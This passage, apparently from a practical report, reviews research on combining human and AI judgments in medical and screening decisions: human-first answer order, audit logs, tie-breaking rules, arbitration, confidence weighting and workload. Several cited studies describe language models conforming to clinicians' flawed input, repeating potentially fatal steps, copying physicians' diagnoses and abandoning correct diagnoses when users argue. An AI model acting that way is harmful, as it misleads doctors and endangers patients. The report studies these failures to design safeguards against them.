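The AI's output contained all three of the physician's diagnoses 48% of the time when it had seen the physician's answer, and 3% of the time when it had seen only the case. For recommended next steps, the overlap was complete 52% of the time when the AI had seen the physician's answer and 24% when it had not. The sample covered only two patient cases and the researchers chose this analysis after the trial, but a difference of roughly 14 instances to one is too large to attribute to chance.

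*Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (Lopez, Everett and colleagues, March 2026) tested this more thoroughly. The researchers gave 61 published medical cases to eight language models in 21 configurations, which differed mainly in how much reasoning the model did before answering. Each configuration received every case under three conditions: alone, with an expert's diagnoses and next steps, and with a flawed version of the expert's input that left out the correct diagnosis and recommended steps an inexperienced doctor might suggest. The researchers ran each combination 20 times and told the models not to mimic the clinician.

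With the expert's input, the models included the correct diagnosis 20.4 percentage points more often on average. The correct diagnosis was on the expert's list, so some of this gain probably came from copying. With the flawed input, they included it 5.4 points less often. GPT-4o lost 29.8 points, while Gemini 3 Pro lost almost nothing. GPT-5 lost 10.4 points without extra reasoning and between 1.7 and 4.4 at its higher reasoning settings.

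The models also picked up dangerous advice. GPT-4o's overlap with the harmful next steps was 34.2 percentage points higher when it had seen them than when it had seen only the case. For Gemini 3 Pro, the rise was at most about half a point. These models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may be harder to sway, but because models differ, an organisation should test the one it uses.

Lopez and colleagues told three models that the clinician was unsure. This recovered the correct diagnoses lost to flawed input and kept the benefit of expert input, but GPT-5 still repeated many of the steps that doctors had rated as potentially fatal.

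A more reliable solution is to run the AI on the case alone and save its answer before it receives anything the person wrote. Lopez and colleagues recommend this "model-first" approach for models that conform easily. It works with the human-first order because the AI's answer can stay hidden until the person has committed to theirs. Saving the first answer also prevents people from rerunning the AI until it agrees with them, since a language model can give different answers to the same case.

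The case file also needs checking for human opinions. A referral letter containing the words "probably pneumonia" gives the AI one, even if the radiologist's own answer is left out. Earlier messages in a chat can also contain opinions, which is why Everett and colleagues told physicians to start a new conversation for each case.

The AI can read the person's answer afterwards and compare it with its own, but its original answer should stay on the screen. When Lopez and colleagues argued for a plausible wrong diagnosis, GPT-4o abandoned a correct one 97% of the time. GPT-5 with reasoning did so only about 6% to 7% of the time, but when its own diagnosis was wrong, it accepted a correct argument in only 26% to 28% of cases. Agreement reached after such a discussion is weak evidence that the diagnosis is right.

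### One case on screen

For the chest X-ray with a nodule behind a rib, the sequence could work like this:

1. Before the radiologist opens the case, the system runs the AI on the film and stores its answer.
2. The first screen shows the film and the patient's history. Beside them are blank fields for the chance of a nodule, its location, a provisional decision and a reason.
3. The radiologist presses "Lock answer".
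4. The second screen shows both answers and the AI's mark on the film.
5. The radiologist keeps or changes the answer and, if it conflicts with the AI's, gives a reason.

The system would store a record such as this:

| Field | Example |
|---|---|
| AI version and input | Version 3.1; film only |
| AI answer and time stored | 70%, left upper lung; 09:02:40 |
| Case opened | 09:14:05 |
| Information shown to radiologist | Film, age, symptoms |
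| First estimate and location | 20%; none marked |
| First decision and reason | No CT; "Lungs look clear" |
| First answer locked | 09:15:22 |
| AI answer shown | 09:15:23 |
| Final estimate and decision | 60%; CT |
| Reason for final answer | "Rounded spot behind rib at AI's mark" |
| Case closed | 09:16:10 |

The radiologist spent 77 seconds on the first judgment and 47 on the second, and moved 80% of the way to the AI's estimate. The first two rows show that the AI answered earlier and from the film alone. The hospital can add the true diagnosis once it is known.

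### Spotting faults in the log

Suppose four radiologists each read several hundred films this way, but the form has a slider that starts at 50% instead of a blank field:

| Radiologist | First estimate exactly 50% | Typical time before locking | Typical time after AI's answer appears | Final estimate same as AI's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2% | 70 seconds | 20 seconds | 10% |
| B | 85% | 6 seconds | 75 seconds | 15% |
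| C | 3% | 5 seconds | 4 seconds | 90% |
| D | 2% | 65 seconds | 25 seconds | 90% |

Radiologist B usually leaves the slider where it is and studies the film only after the AI's answer appears, so B is in effect working with concurrent display. A blank field would stop B from submitting the default, though B could still type any number. Radiologist C moves the slider but hardly looks at the film, then copies the AI. Radiologist D seems to make a real first judgment and then adopts the AI's estimate, which may be sensible if the AI is much more accurate.

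Identical first answers can be legitimate. Most screening mammograms are normal, so a careful reader will often enter "normal" many times in a row. A better check is to compare the first answers with the true findings. If a radiologist's average first estimate is the same for films with and without nodules, the entries are probably placeholders.

The hospital should compare radiologists' speed on the same films, or at least on similar ones, because some films are easy. A long time before locking a judgment doesn't prove that a radiologist was careful, since they may have left the room.

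Edits after the AI's answer appears are normal, and some would happen without it. Quigley-McBride and colleagues cite a study in which fingerprint experts reached a different conclusion 10% of the time when they saw the same prints again. The hospital should therefore count how often edits correct a mistake and how often they introduce one. It should also look for the pattern in Ulery and colleagues' one wrong identification, where almost all the support for the conclusion appeared after the reveal. In the sample record, the radiologist saw the nodule only after the AI had marked it. The AI may have found a real nodule or marked a harmless shadow, and a colleague who sees neither answer could check.

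First answers can also be suspiciously similar to the AI's. If radiologists raise the same false alarms as the AI before its answers are displayed, and colleagues without access to the AI don't, the first group may be seeing its answers some other way, perhaps through the order of the worklist or a second window.

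## Settling a disagreement between the person and the AI

Once the radiologist and the AI have both locked in their answers, the hospital needs a rule for cases where they conflict. The simplest approach is to count a disagreement only when the answers lead to different decisions. In the X-ray example, the threshold for a CT scan is 30%, so the radiologist's 20% and the AI's 70% count as a disagreement. Answers of 40% and 70% would not, because the patient gets a scan either way.

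| Rule | Who settles the disagreement | Do they see the AI's answer? |
|---|---|---|
| Keep or revise | The first person | Yes |
| Tie-break | A second person | No |
| Arbitration | A third reader or a panel | Usually |
| Confidence weighting | A formula | It combines both answers |

### Letting the first person decide

Under the most common rule, the person sees the AI's answer and then makes the final decision. In *Beyond AI advice*, Berger and three co-authors measured how well this works, using more than 41,000 judgments by 1,229 people in earlier experiments. The questions all had two possible answers, such as whether a skin lesion was cancerous, a video was fake or an offender would be rearrested.

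When the AI contradicted people, they switched to its answer 34% of the time if it was right and 20% of the time if it was wrong, a difference of only 14 percentage points. These rates are partly estimates, because in four of the ten datasets different people judged the cases with and without advice.

People can do better than this. In the trial by Everett and colleagues, physicians improved their answers far more often than they worsened them, but the AI was much more accurate than they were and also criticised their reasoning.

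### Letting a second person break the tie

Berger and the co-authors propose a different rule, which they call the *hybrid confirmation tree*:

1. A person and an AI judge the case without seeing each other's answers.
2. If they agree, their answer stands.
3. If they disagree, a second person judges the case without seeing the AI's answer, and that judgment decides.

The researchers simulated this procedure by taking people's unaided answers and trying every possible pair of people on each case. Nobody followed it in the experiments. The tree was more accurate than people with AI advice in all ten datasets, by 0.2 to 6.6 percentage points. The pooled advantage was 4.45 points (95% credible interval 3.7 to 5.3).

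The pooled figure depends heavily on one dataset, in which members of the public predicted rearrests. That dataset supplied more than half of the cases, and the tree's advantage in it was 5.8 points. The unweighted average of the ten differences is 3.4 points. In four datasets, the interval included zero.

In three of the datasets, people answered before seeing the AI's advice and could then revise. The tree beat them by 4.6 to 5.8 points, so its advantage isn't limited to cases where people see the advice together with the question. Asking a second person who starts afresh seems to settle disagreements better than asking the first person to reconsider.

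The published rates show why. In 1,000 average cases, the first person and the AI disagreed about 340 times:

| | Disagreements | Advised person ends up right | Tie-breaker is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI right | 210 | 71 | 149 |
| AI wrong | 130 | 104 | 61 |
| Total | 340 | 175 | 210 |

Tie-breakers sided with the AI in 71% of the disagreements where it was right, and against it in only 47% of those where it was wrong. They were much worse than advised people at rejecting the AI's mistakes, but they were still more accurate overall because the AI was right more often than not. Across all cases, the tree was 10.4 points more accurate than advice when the AI was right and 11.9 points less accurate when it was wrong. By the break-even rule, at those rates the tree is more accurate than advice whenever the AI is right more than about 53% of the time.

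However, accepting the AI's answer in every disagreement would also have settled 210 of the 340 correctly. On these rounded averages, the tie-breakers made the final answers no more accurate than the AI's alone. The results must have differed between datasets, since people were better than the AI in some and worse in others. The tree still ensures that at least one person reached the final answer without the AI's influence. Berger and co-authors regard that as important because society expects people to check AI decisions and take responsibility for them.

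### Calculating the tree's accuracy

Suppose that each person is right with probability *h*, the AI is right with probability *a*, and all their errors are independent. The tree gives the right answer in three situations:

- The first person and the AI are both right, which has probability *h·a*.
- The first person is right, the AI is wrong and the second person is right, which has probability *h*(1 − *a*)*h*, or *h*²(1 − *a*).
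- The first person is wrong, the AI is right and the second person is right, which has probability (1 − *h*)*a·h*.

Adding these gives

accuracy = *h·a* + *h*²(1 − *a*) + *h·a*(1 − *h*)

If people are right 75% of the time and the AI 80%, the three terms are 60%, 11.25% and 15%, and the tree is right 86.3% of the time. The second person judges the 35% of cases where the first person and the AI disagree. In another 5%, both give the same wrong answer, so the second person doesn't review it.

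At the switching rates above, one person with the same skill who gets the AI's advice would be right 78.8% of the time. That total is the 60% of cases where both are right, plus 80% of the 15% where only the person is right, plus 34% of the 20% where only the AI is right.

The formula simplifies to *h*² + 2*h*(1 − *h*)*a*, which is the accuracy of a majority vote among two people and an AI. The tree is equivalent to that vote, except that the second person needs to vote only when the first two votes differ.

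The simpler form also shows that the tree beats the AI alone when *a* is less than *h*² ÷ (*h*² + (1 − *h*)²). When people are right 75% of the time, the limit is 90%, so they can improve on an AI considerably better than they are. When people are right only 60% of the time, the limit is 69%.

People who are guessing can make the final answers much less accurate than a good AI's. In one dataset, people who had to spot fake hotel reviews were right 51% of the time, while the AI was right 87% of the time. With these figures, the formula gives the tree an accuracy of about 69%. The tree was compared 16 times with people who saw an AI's answer and an explanation. It did better in 11 comparisons and worse in three, all from the hotel review dataset.

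### Why correlated errors shrink the gain

The 86.3% figure is too high because it was calculated as if tie-breakers were as accurate on disputed cases as on others. If they perform at the rates in the ten datasets (71% when the AI is right and 47% when it is wrong), the tree's accuracy in the example falls to 81.3%. That is 2.5 points better than one advised person and 1.3 points better than the AI alone.

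Errors overlap mainly because some cases are hard for everyone. Suppose half the cases are easy and half are hard:

| | Easy cases | Hard cases | All cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each person right | 90% | 60% | 75% |
| AI right | 95% | 65% | 80% |
| Tree right | 98.1% | 67.2% | 82.7% |

The people and the AI are as accurate overall as before, but the tree's advantage over the AI has shrunk by more than half. Most disagreements are now about hard cases, where the second person is less reliable. The first person and the AI also make the same mistake in about 7% of cases instead of 5%, and the tree accepts all of those mistakes without further review.

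*The hybrid confirmation tree* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) shows that if people's errors overlap heavily with each other's and with the AI's, the tree can't beat both the AI alone and a vote of three people. The tree does best when people and the AI are about equally accurate but make different mistakes. The paper cites research showing that people's answers tend to resemble other people's more than an AI's, which is a reason to include an AI in the vote.

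An organisation doesn't need most of this theory if it measures how often its tie-breakers are right on disputed cases. In the example, the AI is right in 20 of every 35 disagreements, so tie-breakers must be right more than 57% of the time to improve on the AI. They must be right more than 54% of the time to improve on one advised person. Each extra 10 points of accuracy on disputed cases adds 3.5 points to the tree's overall accuracy.

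### Does the tree need more human work?

Calling in a second person takes more work than having one person decide with AI advice. In the ten datasets, the tree called in a second person for 20% to 49% of cases. The example needs 350 extra judgments per 1,000 cases. If errors were independent, these would produce about 75 more right answers than one advised person, or one for every five extra judgments. At the rates that Berger and co-authors observed, they would produce about 25, or one for every 14. That might be worth the work for cancer diagnoses but not for hotel reviews.

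The difference in work is smaller than these numbers when the tree is compared with the human-first order, because an advised person also has to return to the case when the AI disagrees. In the tree, someone else judges the case from scratch instead, which probably takes longer.

The tree saves work when several people already judge each case. If three people are each right 75% of the time, their majority vote is right 84.4% of the time. When the third person votes only if the first two differ, the vote takes an average of 2.4 people per case, compared with 1.35 for the tree. In six real datasets, Berger and colleagues found that the tree required 28% to 44% fewer human judgments than a three-person vote and was up to 10 percentage points more accurate.

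Breast screening with two readers offers a similar saving. *Artificial Intelligence as Supporting Reader in Breast Screening* (Ng, Glocker and colleagues, 2023) simulated a version of the tree on 280,594 past cases. The AI served as the second reader when it agreed with the first. When it disagreed, a second person read the mammogram, and the case then followed the programme's normal procedure.

Using a second human reader only when the AI disagreed with the first reader cut second human readings by 87%, to 35,199, and the screening results were at least as good as with two human readers. Only 5,056 cases went to arbitration, whereas all 35,199 would have gone if the AI had counted as a full second reader. But Ng and colleagues point out that second readers might behave differently if they saw only disputed cases.

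The same problem affects Berger's results. The simulated tie-breakers didn't know a case was disputed, but a real one would know from the way it arrived, and might take more care or guess that the AI had found something. Mixing disputed cases into the tie-breaker's ordinary work would hide the disagreement but delay the answer.

### Who should break the tie?

Since the second person sees only a minority of cases, an organisation can give that job to its best people. Berger and the co-authors tested this by dividing people into thirds according to their accuracy without AI. The figures show how much more accurate the tree was than the first person with AI advice:

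| First person | Weak tie-breaker | Average tie-breaker | Strong tie-breaker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | −1 point | +9 points | +17 points |
| Average | −3 points | +3 points | +10 points |
| Strong | −3 points | +2 points | +6 points |

A strong tie-breaker helped everyone, and a weak one made the tree slightly worse than advice. The differences are probably exaggerated, because the researchers ranked people by the same unaided answers they then used to break ties. Someone who happened to guess well on those cases would look like a strong tie-breaker. A hospital should choose its tie-breakers by their record on earlier cases.

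The tree may also fail to settle the disagreement when there are more than two possible answers. If a doctor suspects pneumonia and the AI suggests heart failure, the second doctor may diagnose a blood clot in the lung, which leaves no majority. The hospital then needs another way to decide, perhaps a discussion between the two doctors.

### What a panel does with the AI's recalls

Arbitrators in breast screening usually see what the earlier readers thought. Warren, Venton and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening*, tested how arbitrators respond when one of those readers is an AI. The researchers used mammograms from 45,602 women at two London screening centres and replaced the second reader's decision with a Google AI system's. The women's records covered the next 39 months, so the researchers could count cancers that nobody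 had found at the time.

Twenty-two experienced readers, working in pairs, arbitrated 8,732 cases, 3,449 from the original double reading and 5,283 from the combination of one reader and the AI. One centre sent only disagreements to arbitration, and the other sent every case that either reader wanted to recall. Each pair first looked at the woman's current and earlier mammograms and then, without having recorded an answer, saw the first reader's notes and the AI's marks together.

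After arbitration, the two arrangements performed about equally well. Sensitivity was 49.2% with the AI and 48.0% with two human readers, and specificity was 96.8% with the AI and 96.5% with two human readers. Sensitivity is low because the study also counted cancers diagnosed up to three years later. The AI therefore met the study's criterion of being no more than five percentage points worse.

The panel did, however, discard most of the AI's potential to find cancers early. The study included 371 cancers that doctors diagnosed between screening rounds or at the next round. The published percentages imply these numbers:

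| | Two human readers | One reader and AI |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged by at least one reader | 51 | 124 |
| Recalled after arbitration | 21 | 31 |

The arbitrators overruled the AI on 93 women it had correctly flagged for recall. The original screening had found cancer in 13 of them, and the other 80 had cancers that were found later. The arbitrators also overruled 2,307 of the AI's 3,124 wrong recalls, so they were right 96% of the time when they rejected an AI recall.

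Some of the AI's 93 right answers were right by luck. The researchers knew where the cancer was in 84 of these women. The AI had marked the correct place in 44 and the wrong place in 36. The other four had more than one cancer, and the AI had marked one and missed another. An arbitrator who looked at a wrongly placed mark and saw healthy tissue had good reason to dismiss it.

The 44 cancers that the AI marked correctly are more worrying. In 20 of these cases, the AI had also marked other places, which may have made its warning less convincing. Earlier mammograms probably played a part too. They were available for 75% of the 93 women, compared with about 50% of all the cases that went to arbitration with the AI. Unlike the AI, the arbitrators could look at these earlier images, and they may have dismissed a suspicious spot because it hadn't changed since the last screening. This is usually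 sensible, but some cancers grow slowly.

Hiding the AI's marks from the arbitrators, as the confirmation tree would, might have made matters worse. The original readers hadn't acted on most of these cancers, and a third person without a mark to look at could easily have overlooked them too. The tree suits questions where everyone is judging the same visible thing, such as a mole on the skin. When the task is to find something, the location of the AI's mark is useful evidence. As a compromise, arbitrators could record an answer before seeing the marks and then look again, but Warren and colleagues didn't test this.

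The study also shows that extra arbitration can offset some of the work that AI saves. Arbitrations rose from 891 to 2,158 at the centre that arbitrated only disagreements, and from 2,558 to 3,125 at the other. A programme can reduce the number of arbitrations by setting the AI to flag fewer cases, but it would then find fewer cancers.

The arbitrators never saw the AI's confidence in each mark. Warren and colleagues suggest showing it to them, which might help them tell a strong warning from a weak one.

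### Weighting both answers by confidence

A formula can use confidence directly. Yáñez, Luo and colleagues (2024), in *Confidence-weighted integration of human and machine judgments for superior decision-making*, give each judge a score for each case. The score is the judge's confidence, with a plus sign if they answer "yes" and a minus sign if they answer "no". The formula is then

log odds of "yes" = constant + *w*₁ × person's score + *w*₂ × AI's score

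A computer sets the constant and the two weights by fitting the formula to past cases with known answers. A judge who is usually right, and is right more often when confident, gets a large weight.

Suppose the constant is 0, the person's weight is 0.5 and the AI's is 1. The person says "yes" with a confidence of 3 and the AI says "no" with a confidence of 1. The total is 1.5 − 1, or 0.5, which corresponds to a 62% chance that "yes" is right. If the person's confidence had been 1, the total would have been −0.5 and the combined answer would have been the AI's "no".

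Confidence matters here because there are only two judges. If the formula left out confidence and its constant were 0, it would always give the answer of the judge with the larger weight, and the other judge's answer would never affect the result.

Yáñez and colleagues tested the formula on a task in which neuroscientists and language models had to tell a real research abstract from one with altered results. The 171 neuroscientists were less accurate than the models, but their accuracy rose with their confidence, from 63% when it was low to 82% when it was high. They also found different abstracts difficult than the models did. Adding one person to any combination of the three models made it more accurate. When the researchers removed confidence from the formula, adding a person no longer reliably helped.

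Their other task was to identify objects in distorted photographs. Adding a person improved the results there too, but human–AI teams did just as well when the formula ignored how confident each judge was.

The language models in the study were versions of Llama 2, from 2023. Yáñez and colleagues acknowledge that people will have less to add as models improve, since a model that is never wrong wouldn't benefit from human help.

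A formula takes almost no work to run once people have given their answers, and it treats every case the same way. But the organisation needs enough past cases to fit it and has to refit it whenever the AI changes. A radiologist with a good reason to dismiss the AI's mark can influence the formula only by reporting very high confidence, and if radiologists are often wrong when they report high confidence, the formula will give that confidence less weight.

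### Asking the AI to compare the two views

A language model can also compare its own answer with the person's. For each case, Everett and colleagues' system produced a table of possible diagnoses, labelled each as coming from the physician, the AI or both, and summarised the evidence for and against it. Physicians could then question the AI before giving a final answer.

The trial can't show whether the table helped, because both groups had access to it. Of the 43 physicians in the human-first group, 14 asked the AI no further questions, but all 14 still changed something in their answers. They may have been responding to the comparison or just to the AI's own list of diagnoses. The AI also left out the comparison in 10% of the human-first group's cases.

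A comparison like this can create false agreement. If the AI copies a diagnosis from the physician's answer, as it often did in the trial, the table will label it "both", as if each had reached it separately. To prevent this, the software should build the table from the answers each side locked before the exchange. The model could still write the commentary, but it would be describing a disagreement over its own answer, so a physician should check its summary against the case. One participant in the trial noticed that the AI had said the patient had a fever when the recorded temperature was 99.6°F, below the usual threshold.

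Discussing the case with the AI isn't a reliable way to settle a disagreement either, because the outcome depends on the model and on how the person argues. When Lopez and colleagues argued against a correct diagnosis, GPT-5 without extra reasoning gave in to 46% of arguments that included reasons and 17% of bare assertions. Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave in more often to bare assertions (74%) than to arguments with reasons (43%). Lopez and colleagues advise doctors to treat models that rarely change their answers as a separate second opinion and not to expect much from debating with them.

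### Using a second AI

Asking a second model costs much less than asking a second person. *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) describes a question-answering experiment in which human teams could consult two AI agents. When the agents agreed, teams were much less likely to reject a correct answer. The agents agreed in 55% of the 682 cases analysed, and the final answer was correct in all of these. When the agents disagreed, teams became more cautious and made more mistakes. They usually used their own knowledge of the subject to choose between the two answers, and when they did, they were right 91% of the time.

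Agreement between two models won't always be so reliable. The three language models in Spiro's forecasting study made strongly correlated errors, so a second model may repeat the first one's mistake and lead the person to give up a correct answer. Before using a second model as a tie-breaker, an organisation should check how often that model is right on cases where the first model and the person disagreed, just as it would for a human tie-breaker.

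Running the same model several times can remove only the errors that it makes inconsistently. Lopez and colleagues ran each case 20 times after showing the models a clinician's bad advice, and kept only the recommendations that appeared in more than half of the runs. On average, this cut the share of potentially fatal steps that the models repeated from 32% to 5%, and it kept 73% of the helpful steps in a matching test with good advice. GPT-4o still repeated 30% of the potentially fatal steps, because it had copied them in most of its runs.

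## Time, workload and compliance

A tie-breaker judges only disputed cases, but the human-first order requires people to give an extra answer on every case. An organisation therefore needs to know how long that answer takes and whether people will give it properly.

### How many seconds it adds

The published times are hard to compare because researchers measured them from different starting points:

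| Way of working | Compared with | Difference per case |
|---|---|---|
| Human-first order, written cases (Everett and colleagues) | AI's answer first | 57 seconds longer |
| Human-first order, X-rays of dogs (Fogliato and colleagues) | Concurrent display | No clear difference |
| Second-reader marks, lung CT | No AI | 78 seconds longer |
| Concurrent marks, lung CT | No AI | 11 seconds shorter |

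The trials with physicians and veterinary radiologists compared two ways of using AI. The meta-analysis *Impact of Artificial Intelligence Assistance on Radiologist Performance*, the source of the lung figures, compared using AI with not using it, so its figures include the time radiologists spend checking marks. If an unaided reading takes 180 seconds, then on these figures it would take 258 seconds with second-reader marks and 169 with concurrent marks. Second-reader marks would add 78 seconds per scan at a hospital that has no AI, but 89 seconds at one that would otherwise use concurrent marks.

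None of the differences in the table is statistically significant. The second-reader figure comes from three studies, and its 95% confidence interval runs from 58 seconds shorter to 213 seconds longer. The concurrent figure comes from two studies, and its interval is wide enough to include time savings longer than the readings themselves. The direction of the differences is at least plausible, since *The Effects of Artificial Intelligence Assistance on the Radiologists’ Assessment*, an earlier systematic review of lung CT, also found that concurrent reading shortened reporting times and second reading lengthened them.

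Good marks shown from the start can save a lot of time. In the UK lung-screening study *The impact of trained radiographers as concurrent readers*, radiologists took 9.1 minutes per scan when reading alone and 7.2 minutes when a radiographer had already marked the nodules. One radiologist saved almost four minutes and another saved six seconds. The radiologists timed themselves and left some times out, and the figures don't include the radiographers' time.

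Physicians in the trial by Everett and colleagues took an average of 688 seconds per case when they answered first and 631 when the AI did. The p-value of 0.11 for this 57-second difference implies a confidence interval from about 13 seconds shorter to about two minutes longer for the human-first group. After the trial, the researchers excluded from the analysis six physicians who hadn't followed the procedure, all from the human-first group. That group's average rose to 723 seconds, and the resulting 92-second difference was statistically significant.

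The 92 seconds is probably too high because it excludes the six physicians, who must have worked fast (roughly eight minutes a case if they completed a typical number of cases), while the other group kept any physicians who were equally fast. The 57 seconds may be too low because it includes people who skipped steps.

Fogliato and colleagues had expected the human-first order to slow radiologists down substantially, but the two groups averaged 189 and 191 seconds per X-ray. Individual radiologists' averages ranged from just over a minute to more than six, so with 19 participants the study could have missed a difference of over a minute. The researchers also suggest that radiologists who saw the AI's answers from the start considered them more carefully. Those who answered first often spent little time on the AI's answers.

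### The effect of time pressure

In *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure*, Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues (2023) had online participants prescribe medicines to imaginary aliens by working through sets of logical rules. The AI recommended the best medicine 60% of the time, an acceptable but inferior one 20% of the time and a wrong one 20% of the time. In an experiment with 316 people, some saw countdown timers on the screen.

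| | AI's answer from the start | Human-first order |
|---|---|---|
| Time per puzzle, no timers | 76 seconds | 79 seconds |
| Time per puzzle, timers | 41 seconds | 55 seconds |
| Followed advice that wasn't the best, no timers | 41% | 36% |
| Followed advice that wasn't the best, timers | 59% | 44% |

Answering before seeing the AI's advice added almost no time when people weren't under time pressure, and 14 seconds when they were. Overall accuracy was similar in both orders. People who saw the advice from the start followed more of the poor advice, so some of the time they saved under pressure probably came from checking it less.

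The 3-second difference without timers may be unusually small. In an earlier experiment with 159 people, answering first took 17 seconds longer both with and without timers. However, everyone in that experiment worked under both conditions, and people who had worked with a timer tended to stay fast without one.

### A staffing example

Suppose that in a year an organisation judges 100,000 cases and a full-time employee works about 1,600 hours. The table uses four of the time differences above and two assumptions about the net number of errors that answering first prevents.

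| Extra time per case | Extra hours a year | Hours per error avoided (1 in 1,000 cases) | Hours per error avoided (1 in 10,000 cases) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 seconds | 83 | 0.8 | 8 |
| 14 seconds | 389 | 3.9 | 39 |
| 57 seconds | 1,583 | 16 | 158 |
| 78 seconds | 2,167 | 22 | 217 |

At 57 seconds per case, the organisation needs one more full-time employee. The number of cases determines how many people it must hire, but not whether the step is worth it, because

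hours per error avoided = extra seconds per case ÷ (3,600 × errors avoided per case)

Spending 16 hours may be worthwhile to prevent a missed cancer, but probably not to prevent a mislabelled post. It is harder to find out how many errors answering first prevents. In the face-matching experiment, showing advice only after a disagreement led to about nine fewer errors per 1,000 pairs than showing it alongside the faces, but that difference could have been due to chance. The physicians who answered first scored no better than those who saw the AI's answer first. If answering first prevents no errors, the organisation gets only a record of what people thought unaided in return for the extra time.

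The organisation should also consider other uses for the time. In *The impact of artificial intelligence on the reading times of radiologists*, 11 radiologists read 18,680 chest X-rays in their ordinary work, and took an average of 14.8 seconds per X-ray when they couldn't see the AI's results. If answering before seeing the AI's results added 14 seconds per X-ray, a hospital could instead have a second radiologist read almost every X-ray for the same money. The design of the form matters in work this fast, because even one extra field could take a large fraction of the reading time.

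A few seconds per case may hardly matter to a whole department. *How much radiologist time can be saved by implementing AI*, a study of Norwegian breast centres, reports that reading a screening mammogram takes 30 to 60 seconds. It found that replacing one of the two readers with AI would have only a low to moderate effect on radiologists' total workload, because they have so much other work.

Settling disagreements adds to the workload. In the London study of AI as a second reader, Warren and colleagues assumed that an arbitration takes as much time as five ordinary readings. The AI saved 45,602 readings but led to 1,834 more arbitrations, which on that assumption took up a fifth of the time saved.

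### Do people follow the order?

The six physicians who broke the procedure were 14% of the human-first group. Some pasted in the case without their own answers, and others didn't start a new conversation for each case. This happened in a paid one-hour session with a live demonstration and a facilitator on hand, so busy hospital staff might well skip more steps. Leaving out their own answers did at least keep the AI from copying them.

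A more serious departure is looking at the AI's answer before finishing one's own reading. Zheng, Chough and colleagues (2006), in *Actual versus intended use of CAD systems in the clinical environment*, watched ten experienced radiologists read 635 mammograms with software meant as a second reader. For microcalcifications, tiny specks of calcium that can be an early sign of cancer, most of the radiologists used the marks almost as a filter and largely ignored areas without any. When the software marked a cluster of specks, they searched the full set of images for others less than 15% of the time. The three radiologists who did most of the careful searching said they knew they were exceptions and thought they were slower.

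The same radiologists often dismissed marks for possible masses, especially when a mark appeared in only one of the two views of the breast. They seem to have relied on the software for the tedious search for specks and on their own reading for larger lesions. The study is small and the software is old, but people who know they are being watched usually follow rules more closely, so departures from the intended order may have been larger in everyday practice. Calling software a "second reader" evidently doesn't ensure that people use it second. Hiding the marks until the radiologist had locked in an answer would have prevented this shortcut, but the radiologist could still have given a careless first answer.

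### Token answers and reduced effort

People who know that they will get advice and can revise their answer have a reason to start with a rough guess. A rough guess would defeat the purpose of answering first. It would also inflate the weight of advice, because people readily move away from a number they never believed in.

Token answers are hard to identify from the entries alone. Fogliato and colleagues' form started the likelihood of every finding at 0%, and radiologists in the two groups left about three quarters of these values unchanged. The researchers couldn't tell whether the radiologists were certain that a finding was absent or just didn't bother to move the slider. Most of the zeros could be sincere, since about 93% of the possible findings were absent.

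A person may also try less hard because the AI will check the case too, as non-experts did in the eye-tracking experiment by Du-Crow and colleagues. Reading times suggest that something similar happens when radiologists can see that the AI has found nothing. In the study of 18,680 chest X-rays, radiologists spent 10.8 seconds on films the AI had cleared when they could see its result, and 13.1 seconds when they couldn't. When the AI had found an abnormality, they took about 18.5 seconds either way. They therefore saved time only on the films the AI had cleared, which is efficient if the AI was right but dangerous if it missed something. Reading times alone can't show whether it was right.

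Eisemann and colleagues found a larger gap in reading time in German breast screening. The median reading took 16 seconds for mammograms tagged as normal, 30 seconds for untagged ones and 99 seconds for those with a safety-net alert. The mammograms tagged as normal were presumably easier, though.

### How users rate each order

The veterinary radiologists preferred to see the AI's answers from the start. They called the AI useful for 36% of X-rays with concurrent display and 17% in the human-first order, and the gap widened during the experiment. On a 7-point scale, they rated its effect on their speed at 4.2 with concurrent display and 2.5 when they answered first, although the two groups took about the same time. Those who answered first also gave lower ratings for accuracy, confidence and willingness to use the tool in daily work. With so few participants, only the difference for speed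 was close to the usual threshold for significance (p = 0.05).

The physicians in Everett and colleagues' trial liked both orders. Nearly all said they enjoyed using the tool (98% of the human-first group and 96% of the AI-first group) and would use it in their jobs (95% and 96%). They had volunteered for a study of AI, so they may have been unusually enthusiastic. The interface probably mattered too. Fogliato and colleagues suggest that the radiologists were dissatisfied because they had to reopen a diagnosis they had just completed. If so, an organisation can make the human-first order more popular by showing people only the points where the AI disagrees.

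### Asking for a first answer on a random sample

An organisation could require people to answer before seeing the AI's answer in a random 5% of cases, and show the AI's answer from the start in the rest. At 14 extra seconds per case, this would add about 19 hours a year for 100,000 cases, compared with 389 hours if every case required a first answer. The sample would show how accurate people are unaided and how often the AI changes their answers for better or worse. It would not protect the other 95% of cases from anchoring.

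Mixing the orders might even make people less careful on those cases. Swaroop and colleagues gave some participants a random mixture of puzzles with no AI, with advice from the start and with advice after a first answer. Without timers, on the puzzles with advice from the start, these participants followed poor advice more often than people who always saw advice from the start, and they took 60 seconds per puzzle instead of 76. The researchers call this a scarcity effect, in which people rely more on help they don't always get. They found no such effect under time pressure. Since a third of the puzzles in the mixture had no AI help, the effect might be weaker if only the timing of the advice varied.

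### Saving the step for certain people or cases

The same experiment offers some support for using the human-first order selectively. Swaroop and colleagues divided participants into two halves by how often they followed poor advice. Under time pressure, the half who followed it more often scored 55% on hard puzzles when they saw the advice from the start and 70% when they answered first. On easy puzzles, answering first only slowed them down. The other half did about as well in either order on hard puzzles and were faster with the advice from the start.

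This analysis was exploratory, and each group probably included only about two dozen people. The gain may also be exaggerated if the researchers sorted people using the same answers they then compared, because anyone who happened to copy several wrong answers would look like an overrelier who does badly with early advice. But people's tendency to follow poor advice in the first half of the session predicted their behaviour in the second half, so an organisation could plausibly use people's earlier cases to identify who needs the step.

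The way the system selects cases mustn't give away the AI's answer. If radiologists have to answer first only when the software suspects a nodule, they can infer its suspicion from the blank form. Selecting cases by type avoids this, as does adding enough randomly chosen cases that radiologists can no longer infer the AI's answer from the form.

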